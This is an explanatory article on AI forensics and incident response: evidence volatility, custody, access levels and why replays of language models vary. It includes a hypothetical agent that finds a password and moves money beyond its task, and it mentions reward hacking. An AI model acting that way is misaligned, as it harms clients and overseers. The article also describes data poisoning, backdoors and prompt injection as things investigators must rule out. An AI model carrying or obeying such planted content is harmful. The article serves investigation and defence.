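# Forensic investigation of AI systems and the work of AI security incident response teams

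## What an AI forensic investigation is, and who responds to an AI incident

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why, and who or what was responsible, and they handle the evidence so that a court, a regulator or an opposing expert can test their findings. The field grew out of digital forensics, which does the same for ordinary computers. It is closely related to incident response, which involves limiting the damage and warning others who run similar systems.

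Suppose a financial advice firm offers its clients an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. An attacker may have tampered with the data behind the model or slipped a false document into the files the assistant consults. The model's supplier may have released a bad update, or the assistant may have made a mistake without anyone interfering. A client could not tell these causes apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) follow a case of this kind from the first collection of evidence to the final report in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. In their version, the firm, the supplier and a regulator end up with different degrees of confidence about the same events.

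### Conventional digital forensics

Most rules of digital forensics guard against the objection that the evidence changed after the event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide the work into four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Collection means finding and acquiring the evidence, and preservation means keeping it so that the investigator can demonstrate its integrity. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a manual for the US standards agency NIST, describes largely the same process as collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Examination means sifting the data, such as picking five relevant records out of a firewall log that holds millions. The manual treats preservation as a duty in every phase.

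Investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) call this ranking the order of volatility. Their example starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by main memory and the tables of running processes and network routes, then temporary files and the disk, and finally logs on other machines, the network layout and archival media. They warn administrators not to shut a machine down before collection is complete, because much evidence is lost when the power goes off and an intruder may have rigged the shutdown scripts to destroy more. The RFC Editor still lists the document as best current practice, under *BCP 55*. Kent and colleagues recommend weighing volatility against the likely value of each source and the effort needed to collect it.

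A disk is the simplest thing to preserve. The investigator copies every bit on it, then runs the original and the copy through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit changes the string, so matching strings show that the copy is exact. The investigator then puts the original in secure storage. Brezinski and Killalea advise making a second copy for the analysis, because opening files alters the record of when someone last opened them.

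Along with the copies, investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of who found each item, who held it and when, how they stored it and how it changed hands. Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators to be ready to testify about these details, "perhaps years later". An expert for the other side can use the copy, the hash and the custody record to confirm that the data is the same, then run the same tools and check whether they produce the same findings.

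Kent and colleagues' rule for reports applies directly to the advice firm. When an event has two or more plausible explanations, the analyst should try methodically to prove or disprove each, and "no conclusion can yet be drawn" is an acceptable result.

### The parts of an AI system, and what changes

Developers create a language model through training, an automated process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a large body of examples, called training data. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. They often train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

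The model produces each response from one stretch of text, called the context window. This contains the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents that the surrounding software has added. Those documents often come from a retrieval store, a searchable collection such as the advice firm's product sheets. An agent is a model connected to tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files or place orders. An agent's trace is the stored record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls, in order.

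An incident can start in any of these parts. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. If the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger is present, it has a backdoor. In prompt injection, an attacker leaves the model unchanged and hides instructions in a document that it will read and then follow.

Ordinary software usually fails because of a fault in its code, and an investigator can hope to find the faulty line, but a language model's fault may lie in its weights, which contain no such line. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) paired the questions that arise in AI investigations with the traces that might answer them, and judged whether a technique exists for each pair. They concluded that investigators can use established methods to determine which actions an AI system performed, from logs and records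 of tool use, but that linking those actions to the input that caused them requires methods that do not yet exist. Intent is even harder to establish. Staeves and colleagues hold that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a trait deliberately or it emerged by accident.

Asking the system the same question again may also produce a different answer, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a replay can also depend on the model version, the settings, the contents of the retrieval store, the state of the tools, and routing that silently sends a request to one model or another. A failed replay therefore proves little, since the harmful answer may have been a rare one or the investigator may have rebuilt the conditions slightly wrong.

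The evidence is also split between organisations. The advice firm has its own prompts, logs, trace and retrieval store, while the supplier holds the weights and training data. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case it later learns that the supplier has already updated the model. Suppliers have strong commercial reasons to keep changing the models they rent out, so investigators can't rely on a model staying the same, as they can with a seized disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also draw up an order of volatility for AI systems, in which the most durable evidence tends to be the hardest for the injured party to obtain.

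These authors differ somewhat on where an investigator should focus. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider training data and its history often the most telling evidence on questions of poisoning or origin. Staeves and colleagues would often start with design documents, audit results and version histories, which need no special technique, and leave the model itself until last. They tested their catalogue of traces on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car, and most of the 30 items they found in the public file were company policies, documentation and audits. This is weak support, because it is only one case and the most common items in a file may not be the ones that decided it. Still, Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that techniques for examining weights yield indications, not automatic proof of cause, so ordinary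 records are the safer place to start.

### Two meanings of "AI forensics", and the field since 2019

"AI forensics" here means the investigation of AI systems themselves. Staeves and colleagues, like Dehghantanha and Homayoun, reserve the term for this meaning. Much of the literature instead uses it to mean applying AI to help with ordinary forensic work, such as sorting seized files, which Staeves and colleagues call "AI for forensics".

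The term "AI forensics" in this sense goes back to Baggili and Behzadan's *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019). They observed that AI safety research had concentrated on preventing failures, while companies were putting AI into critical systems faster than the research could keep up. They concluded that failures were inevitable and that police and insurers would want findings that could stand up in law. They defined the new field as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. In their account, an investigation should establish the sequence of events that led to the failure, where it happened, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it.

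They divided the field by what is being examined. Training forensics covers the data and the training process. Substrate forensics covers the underlying hardware and software, and is mostly ordinary digital forensics. Application forensics covers the product built around the model. Model forensics examines the model itself, including whether it is authentic, who made it and with what tools (they call this "ballistics"), and whether it contains a backdoor.

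Baggili and Behzadan also set the field a legal standard, the Daubert test, which US courts have used to judge expert evidence since 1993. Courts consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The error rate is the difficult requirement for model forensics. An investigator without access to a model may instead study an imitation built from its inputs and outputs, and Baggili and Behzadan wrote in 2019 that such work would need a way to quantify its uncertainty. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list this gap as open in 2026. Staeves and colleagues similarly complain that methods for explaining a model's output have not been evaluated for forensic use and give results without any measure of uncertainty. On this evidence, much of model forensics would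 have trouble meeting the Daubert test today.

Most work in the years between addressed single parts of the problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite, for example, studies of how to tell whether one model derives from another, of tools for reconstructing a failed model's state, and of the traces one particular agent leaves. Two papers from 2026 try to bring these parts together. Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise the field by what the investigator can access, because someone who has the model's weights can draw different conclusions about the same incident than someone who has seen only its outputs. They also distinguish forensics from auditing, which examines a model before release, and from monitoring, which tracks it continuously. Forensics takes place after an incident and must produce findings that hold up when challenged.

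Staeves and colleagues organise the evidence by the stage of an AI system's life at which each trace arises. They object that the 2019 definition covers only failures and so leaves out AI that serves as evidence without having failed, such as a chatbot that worked normally while someone used it to commit a crime. The objection is fair for police work but matters less to a response team, whose cases usually begin because something went wrong. Both frameworks are early proposals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call theirs a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations, and Staeves and colleagues have only the one crash to support theirs.

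### Attack, control incident and malfunction

The advice firm's trouble could be any of three kinds of incident. In a compromise, an attacker has interfered with the system, for instance by poisoning its data, injecting a prompt or swapping the model for another. In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action beyond its task or the limits of its oversight, and neither an operator nor an attacker told it to. For example, an agent told to tidy up a client's records might find a password among them and use it to move money. In a malfunction, the system works as its makers built it and nobody has interfered with it, but its output is wrong and does harm. A malfunction can look harmless in the logs because every entry is normal.

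Official categories are coarser. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two. "AI under attack" covers compromises of an AI system's security, such as prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system whose security is intact, including criminal use of a working model, invented facts, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. A control incident would fall into this second category alongside an invented fact. This grouping doesn't suit investigators, because an invented fact is a single wrong output, while a control incident requires them to reconstruct a chain of actions, check which limits applied to the agent and rule out that anybody instructed the agent to act that way.

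Ruling out an attacker is hard. If an agent acts against its owner's wishes because it followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, the incident is a compromise. If the investigator finds no such instruction, the agent may have acted unprompted, or the firm may not have kept a record of the context window. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend including "benign but harmful" behaviour as the null hypothesis, the explanation that stands unless evidence contradicts it. This keeps investigators from blaming an attacker for every bad answer. But they acknowledge that attackers can take advantage of it by passing off their work as error, because AI systems are known to be unreliable.

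### Response teams and sharing centres

The computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, dates from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). For 72 hours William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the US defence research agency, answered queries and coordinated efforts at Berkeley and MIT to identify and stop the worm. Six days later, according to Communications of the ACM, they sent the head of DARPA a confidential memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team" staffed around the clock. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start the team there.

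The National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* credits an informal network of internet users with managing and resolving the emergency, while FIRST, the international forum of response teams, describes isolated and uncoordinated efforts, with much duplication and conflicting fixes. Both accounts can be true, since volunteers did stop the worm and a coordinator would have saved them much work. DARPA (1988) drew that lesson when it announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT, in December. It argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house, so the team would put outside experts in touch with affected users and government authorities, and would serve as a prototype for other communities. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Carnegie Mellon registered "CERT" as a mark and encourages "CSIRT" as the generic term.

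A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, is a unit or capability that helps a defined constituency to prevent, detect, handle and respond to computer security incidents, according to the FIRST definition reproduced in CISO2CISO's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework*. The constituency may be one company, a university or a whole country. A CSIRT protects its organisation's own infrastructure, while a product security incident response team, or PSIRT, deals with flaws and incidents in the products its organisation makes, as IANS's *Guidance to Create a PSIRT that Improves Incident Response* (2023) explains. In practice people use these terms more loosely, and FIRST's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024) acknowledges that their meanings shift somewhat with context. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a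 membership body, usually for one industry, that circulates threat information among its members.

In the advice firm's case, the firm's CSIRT would secure the logs and decide whether to switch the assistant off. The supplier's PSIRT would take the firm's report and check the model. A financial-sector ISAC could send other firms the indicators of compromise, which are observable signs, such as a file hash or a network address, that those firms can use to check whether the same thing has happened to them. A newer kind of team, the AI-CSIRT, handles incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Carnegie Mellon's institute runs one.

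These arrangements were developed to deal with attacks. If nobody attacked the advice firm, the incident may fall outside a security incident team's remit, even though the clients lost just as much money. The US government's AI Action Plan instructs NIST to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams, and Raunak and Cihon describe two strands of this work. One updates existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI. The other will produce separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to harm to national security and public safety.

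## What traces an AI system leaves, and who can reach them

Before a response team can secure the evidence in a case like the advice firm's, it has to know what evidence might exist and who holds it. Staeves and colleagues created the Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) as a guide to what might exist. They listed the traces left by each development step in 20 existing models of how organisations build AI, then regrouped the steps into seven stages that each leave their own kinds of trace. They stopped adding to the list once at least three further publications had yielded nothing new.

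### Evidence from the seven stages

Governance and quality assurance run alongside all the other stages and cover planning, testing, auditing and monitoring. Most of the traces they leave are ordinary documents. An old audit or a version history can show what the system was like on a particular date, and user complaints can help date the first odd behaviour. If a company sold data it collected about its users, the buyer may still have a copy after the company has deleted its own.

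An investigator of data acquisition can look for the data itself, access logs on the server it came from, and records of negotiations and payments if a broker sold it. During data preparation, developers clean, sort and label the data, and sometimes save intermediate versions. An investigator can compare these to find the step at which somebody altered the data. If those versions are gone, the operating system may still have records of which programs ran and which files changed.

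Model development leaves behind weights, checkpoints and training settings. Some developers also mark a model by training it to memorise an artificial, abnormal example, which can help them recognise a copy.

Model integration means building a product around the model. Even ChatGPT includes a web page, checks on what users type and processing of the model's output. These components vary so much that Staeves and colleagues don't try to list them. They advise investigators to work out which components run before, during, after and independently of the model's work, and then to look for the traces of each.

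During deployment, the developer or operator moves the finished system to the machines where it will run. The sender and the recipient may both hold a copy of the model, and a difference between the copies can be essential evidence. Configuration files can help an investigator determine which outside services the system depended on and who was responsible for them.

The last stage is use. Its traces include stored prompts and answers, records of tool calls, and text that the model generated but the user never saw, such as its step-by-step reasoning. Suppliers typically also keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence left when an investigator can't access the model.

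Staeves and colleagues deliberately left the stages unordered. Developers go back and forth between them and skip some. When a company buys ready-cleaned data, for instance, preparation comes before acquisition. Staeves and colleagues considered drawing arrows for the typical connections, but feared that an investigator who had placed a crime at one stage would ignore the later ones. If someone poisoned the data behind the advice firm's assistant, the crime belongs to data acquisition if it happened before the supplier obtained the data, and to data preparation if it happened afterwards. In both cases, the first signs would be in the clients' conversations, which belong to the use stage.

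The catalogue has no stage for the end of a system's life. Staeves and colleagues left out deletion logs and certificates of destruction because these mostly bear on whether someone destroyed evidence, a subject they set aside. This gap matters to response teams because a supplier may have retired the model before anyone investigates it.

### The test on the Uber crash

Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the Uber crash that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. They chose this crash partly because the investigators had assessed both the developer and the person in the driver's seat, and because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had published its file of 44 documents. All 30 AI-related items they found in the file fitted somewhere in the catalogue. Of these, 26 belonged to governance, including one that also counted as model integration,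 and the other four came from use. None came from data acquisition, data preparation, model development or deployment, so the test could not show whether the catalogue works for those stages.

Investigators needed the four items from use to establish what the car did. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's sensor data and logs. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions and so failed to predict that she was crossing. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

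Company policies fill most of the file, and they mattered to the findings too. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators could reach these findings without examining a model's weights.

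This supports Staeves and colleagues' advice to start with ordinary records. In one respect, though, the car was easier to investigate than a language model, because its software recorded a named classification at each moment and investigators could compare those names with the design.

The NTSB also depended on the company it was investigating. Uber's self-driving division supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor readings. When the investigators wanted to know whether the updated software would have avoided the crash, Uber ran the simulation itself and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

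### How fast the evidence disappears

The conventional order of volatility ranks the places where a computer stores data, from processor to archive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an AI system needs a different ranking, with nine layers that run from a single request passing through the model back to the model's training.

While a model processes a request, its specialised chips, called accelerators, hold activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. They also hold a key-value cache, which stores results for text the model has already read so the model does not have to process it again. In the retrieval store, each passage usually has an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find passages with a similar meaning.

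| Layer | What it holds | How fast it goes | Recovery today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Activations, key-value cache and other working state | Within a request or between requests | Mostly an aspiration; usually needs recording tools in place beforehand |
| 2. Context window | Everything the model read for one response | With the request, unless the system stores it | Possible if the serving software logged or intercepted it |
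| 3. Network and tool traffic | Requests, responses and tool calls in transit | As soon as the transmission ends | Possible only if someone was capturing traffic at the time |
| 4. Ordinary memory of the host computer | Working state of the serving and agent software | When the program stops or the power goes off | Possible in principle, but support for reading AI software's data structures is poor |
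| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Depends on how long the operator or supplier keeps them | Usually easy, if the logs exist |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents and their embeddings | Changes as people add, remove or re-index documents | Possible, but only as a snapshot of one moment |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Stored actions and accumulated notes | Memory changes as the agent works | Possible where the software records them, which is increasingly common |
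| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained numbers | Relatively stable | Straightforward for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and the process that produced the model | The most stable layer | Usually possible only for the original developer |

Their practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. The advice firm should therefore save its logs and copy its retrieval store before negotiating with the supplier over training data.

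The ranking describes how evidence tends to decay, but suppliers' settings determine how long much of it lasts. Some of the key-value cache now survives longer than the first row suggests. Microsoft typically clears the cache on its Azure service after 5 to 10 minutes without activity, and always within an hour of its last use, but an extended option keeps it for up to 24 hours. OpenAI may also keep encrypted cache data on individual machines for up to 24 hours. An outside investigator would still need the supplier to extract and decrypt the data.

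Logs of an AI system's use may never have existed, because some services don't record it by default. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several developers, have to switch on the recording of prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Even then, the service records only calls made through one particular access point, so a firm that sends some of its traffic by another route could find gaps in the record after an incident. Each recorded entry includes the time, the caller's identity, the model's identifier, the request and the response.

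Suppliers' copies expire as well. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar 30-day limit for text that customers send or receive through its programming interface. Both companies make exceptions, for example where the law requires longer storage. The advice firm's assistant went wrong over several weeks, so by the time anyone noticed, the supplier might already have deleted the earliest conversations, which an investigator would want in order to date the change.

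A deleted retrieval store, or searchable document collection, may briefly be recoverable. OpenAI keeps the stores it hosts until the customer deletes them, then takes 30 days to remove them from its servers. If someone at the firm deleted a store to get rid of a suspect document, the firm would have reason to contact the supplier at once.

### White-, grey- and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, according to what an investigator can actually obtain.

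An investigator with white-box access can examine the model's weights and checkpoints, its training and fine-tuning data, its settings, and the process that produced it. The standard case is a developer investigating its own model.

Grey-box access means having the records of the deployed system, such as its logs, prompts, retrieval store, agent traces and configuration, but not the underlying model's weights or training data. A company that rents a model is usually in this position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common position in practice, and the one in which people most often first detect an incident.

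Black-box access means seeing only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator or an outside response team often starts with only this access and needs the supplier's cooperation to learn more. Suppliers have no standard procedure for disclosing that further evidence.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their levels of access as a coarse shorthand, and real access is often patchier. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the operator's instructions to the model.

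Access comes first in their scheme, but the kind of system still matters because an agent leaves tool records that a simple classifier doesn't. Staeves and colleagues add that when several companies split the work, the same traces end up in different places, and their location determines which jurisdiction and legal process apply. The two frameworks work fairly well together. A regulator could use FALC to decide what to ask for, and the access levels to decide what it may conclude if a company refuses.

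The evidence that disappears fastest is available only if someone arranged to record it beforehand. The supplier usually keeps the evidence that lasts longest, which is often the evidence that best explains the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility-reachability inversion. As a result, the party first harmed often can't reach the most useful evidence.

The supplier may not have everything either. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers can have the company keep none of their prompts or responses after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child abuse material. OpenAI is also testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests but shows its staff only the category and severity of an alert. These arrangements protect confidential data, as a financial firm may be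 obliged to do. But they leave the supplier with the weights and no record of what the model read, while the customer may have the only copy of the conversation, so neither could properly investigate an incident alone.

When a model runs on the user's own computer, much of the evidence is in one place. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs for running language models, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on clean Windows and Linux systems and searched the disk and memory for traces. The traces included plain-text prompt histories and detailed logs of which models had run. The programs also keep downloaded models on the machine, in files that combine the weights with descriptive data, so an investigator who seizes the computer may get both the weights and the conversations, though not the training data.

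The programs store their traces in different places, and llama.cpp has no standard location, so an investigator has to find out where the user put it. Murtuza's results apply to individual workstations and assume that the user hasn't encrypted the disk or shredded files. They provide little information about a model running on a company's servers.

### The advice firm's case, seen from three sides

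Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider five possible causes of the advice firm's trouble: poisoned data, a false document, a bad update, a prompt injection, and a weakness in the checks that should have blocked the unauthorised transaction.

The firm has grey-box access. It freezes the retrieval store and exports the agent's traces with hashes and timestamps. It then tests the suspect document, which doesn't reproduce the steering on its own. The records indicate that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this finding as medium-confidence.

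That seems about right, because a failed replay doesn't rule out the document as the cause. The checks may also have a weakness, even if they ran as configured. The assistant still made an unauthorised transaction, so the configuration may have been too permissive.

The supplier has white-box access and saves the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training settings. It uses training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which examples contributed most to a model's behaviour, to link the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this conclusion as high confidence.

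The regulator has black-box access, so it can save only transcripts and the version names that others have reported. Because the supplier has already changed the model, the regulator works with a surrogate, an imitation of the original system. It can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in something the model read. It has low confidence in its conclusion. Model version attestation, which is verifiable proof of which model version produced an answer, would have given it stronger evidence.

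The firm then files a report that combines the findings. It assigns high confidence to the claim about poisoned fine-tuning data, medium confidence to the route through its own deployment, and low confidence to the behaviour observed from outside.

Grading each claim separately keeps the strongest finding from making the others seem better supported than they are. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented this case and assigned the grades by judgement. In it, the supplier cooperates and finds the fault in its own fine-tuning data. A real supplier facing a lawsuit would have an interest in blaming the firm's documents, and the firm couldn't check that claim without access to the model. The supplier may therefore have high confidence in a finding that others have less reason to trust.

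### Which questions investigators can answer today

Staeves and colleagues paired investigators' questions with traces and judged separately whether investigators can obtain each trace and whether they can analyse it. For each pair, established methods may be enough, existing methods may need adapting, or the analysis may require a new technique.

Established methods are enough when ordinary records contain the answer. Investigators can find out where a developer got its data and when abnormal behaviour first appeared. They can also check whether someone replaced the model during deployment by examining the deployment process and comparing the packaged model's hashes from before and after its transfer. Different hashes mean the file changed, and investigators can compare them without understanding how the model works.

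Checking whether someone altered the training data requires adapted methods, mainly because modern training sets are too large to read by hand. Staeves and colleagues consider automated searches for anomalies too unreliable at present.

Investigators need new techniques to answer most questions about the model itself. One such question is how a particular set of data affected the finished model. Developers still find good models largely by trying different settings and keeping the best result, and Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic method that can reliably predict what a given change will do. Another question is whether a model is a stolen copy or was legitimately trained for a similar purpose. Investigators may have checkpoints, training settings and hidden markings, but they have no established way to answer the question from them. Theft also involves two models, so investigators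 have to go through the stages separately for each.

"Established" here means that a method exists, not that every investigator can use it. The firm that rents its model can't compare the packaged files if the supplier holds both copies, though the comparison may be routine for the supplier.

The two frameworks also disagree about the most volatile evidence. Staeves and colleagues have no category for traces that require new techniques to obtain, because their sample cases didn't need one and AI systems leave traces in the same places as other programs. Their catalogue omits accelerator memory, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun put at the top of their list, though they consider its recovery largely aspirational. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account is more convincing here, at least for the activations, which may disappear before a request is finished.

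Their disagreement over training data matters more for the advice firm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give their highest grade, "high confidence", to the supplier's link between the poisoned examples and the assistant's behaviour. Staeves and colleagues would class the effect of data on a model as a question that requires new techniques. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that attribution methods are often approximate in large models, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce, so their grade seems too high.

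Neither framework has had a conclusive test, because the Uber file contained no training data. Still, based on both frameworks, a sensible next step for the supplier is to treat the attribution result as a lead and check the access logs and version history to find who added the poisoned examples.

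## Preserving evidence and replaying a system whose answers vary

The advice firm can copy its logs and documents, but it can't make the assistant repeat last month's answer on demand. Investigators therefore need to preserve both these records and the conditions under which the assistant produced each answer.

### Freezing each kind of evidence

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words and word fragments). If an investigator hashes only the weights, someone could change another file unnoticed. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has a format that makes such changes detectable. The supplier hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the whole list with one digital signature. The list can also include datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the evidence.

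Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models and checking their signatures. The person checking a model names the signer they expect, and the tool compares the files with the signature. NVIDIA says it signs each model version in the tool's format. IBM publishes instructions for checking its Granite models and tells users to first make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in their copy. After an incident, a supplier can sign the deployed weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning data in the same way, and record the time and the signer in the chain of custody.

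The firm should take a versioned snapshot of the retrieval store, because people keep changing it. It should stop updates or use the database's snapshot function, then copy the documents, embeddings and search settings together and hash the result. If it saves only the documents and later recomputes the embeddings with different software, the same question may retrieve different passages. If somebody removed the false document last week, today's snapshot won't contain it, so the firm also needs older backups and the store's change log.

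Logs are easier to preserve. The firm exports them in their original form, notes the time zone and any error in the server's clock, and hashes the export at once. It should keep each request's identifier so that the supplier can find the matching entry in its own records.

Web pages that an agent has read are harder to preserve. A page may have changed by the time an investigator opens it, and some sites send different content to different visitors. The best evidence is the text the agent's browsing tool received, saved at that moment with the address, the time and a hash. If the tool kept no copy, an investigator can still save the current page and look for an archived one, but neither is certain to match what the agent read.

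An outside investigator can preserve only the exchange itself. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study that sent 200 requests to each of several commercial models, includes a good example of a deployment record. The record gives the three-minute period in which all the calls ran, the server address, the model name requested and the model name returned. It lists the default settings as unknown because the suppliers don't disclose them. One returned name was "mistral-large-latest", which looks like a label for whatever version is newest, so a regulator with only that name could not tell which model had answered.

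### What a matching hash shows

Matching hashes show that a file hasn't changed, and a valid signature shows who signed it. Neither shows that the model was free of backdoors when the supplier signed it, or that the supplier's servers used that file to answer a particular client.

Saving a model's weights in another file format changes the file's hash, even though every number stays the same. Developers also compress models by rounding the weights to fewer digits, called quantization, which changes the hash but leaves the model behaving nearly the same. So a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering, and a thief can give a stolen model a new hash by saving it in another format.

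Careful measurement can still distinguish a compressed copy of a model from the original. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compared models' outputs with those of a trusted reference copy and could detect compression to four bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would not have revealed it, so a supplier has to preserve the serving software and its settings along with the model.

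### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, an investigator also needs the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, to repeat the same choices.

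Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make their answers repeatable. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at that setting for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Some suppliers also ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation as saying that setting the temperature on its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. An investigator who logs "temperature 0" may therefore be recording a setting that the supplier never applied.

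Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run language models split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of customers' requests the server is handling together. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by the developer Simon Willison, identified changes in batch size as server load changes as the main reason hosted models' answers vary. In the company's test, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

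Such small errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can become very different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's answers diverged on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. With the more precise 32-bit format, they diverged on 2.2%. On a harder test of just 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16. An investigator who replays an incident on different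 hardware could see an effect this large even if nobody had changed the model.

In one set of tests, the wording of answers varied more than the actions that followed from them. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) changed only the other requests in a batch, and the outputs matched in 52.59% of comparisons. In a separate test of 188 requests that called for a tool, the tool call changed in two. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone investigating the advice firm's unauthorised transaction, but two in 188 is about 1%, and a busy assistant may handle thousands of requests a day.

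The input can also change without anyone noticing. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% more of the answers differed between GPUs, which looked like a hardware problem. Investigators should therefore save the exact text the model received, because the template and the user's question may not be enough to rebuild it. They should also save any retrieved passages, since the store may return different ones later.

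Suppliers also replace models and serving software without telling customers. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists these silent updates as one reason its results might not repeat. The study limited the problem by running the compared methods on the same day, using fixed model versions where suppliers offered them, and repeating the work on a model with public weights. An investigator can do the first two, but neither will restore a version the supplier has withdrawn.

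### Work on repeatable answers

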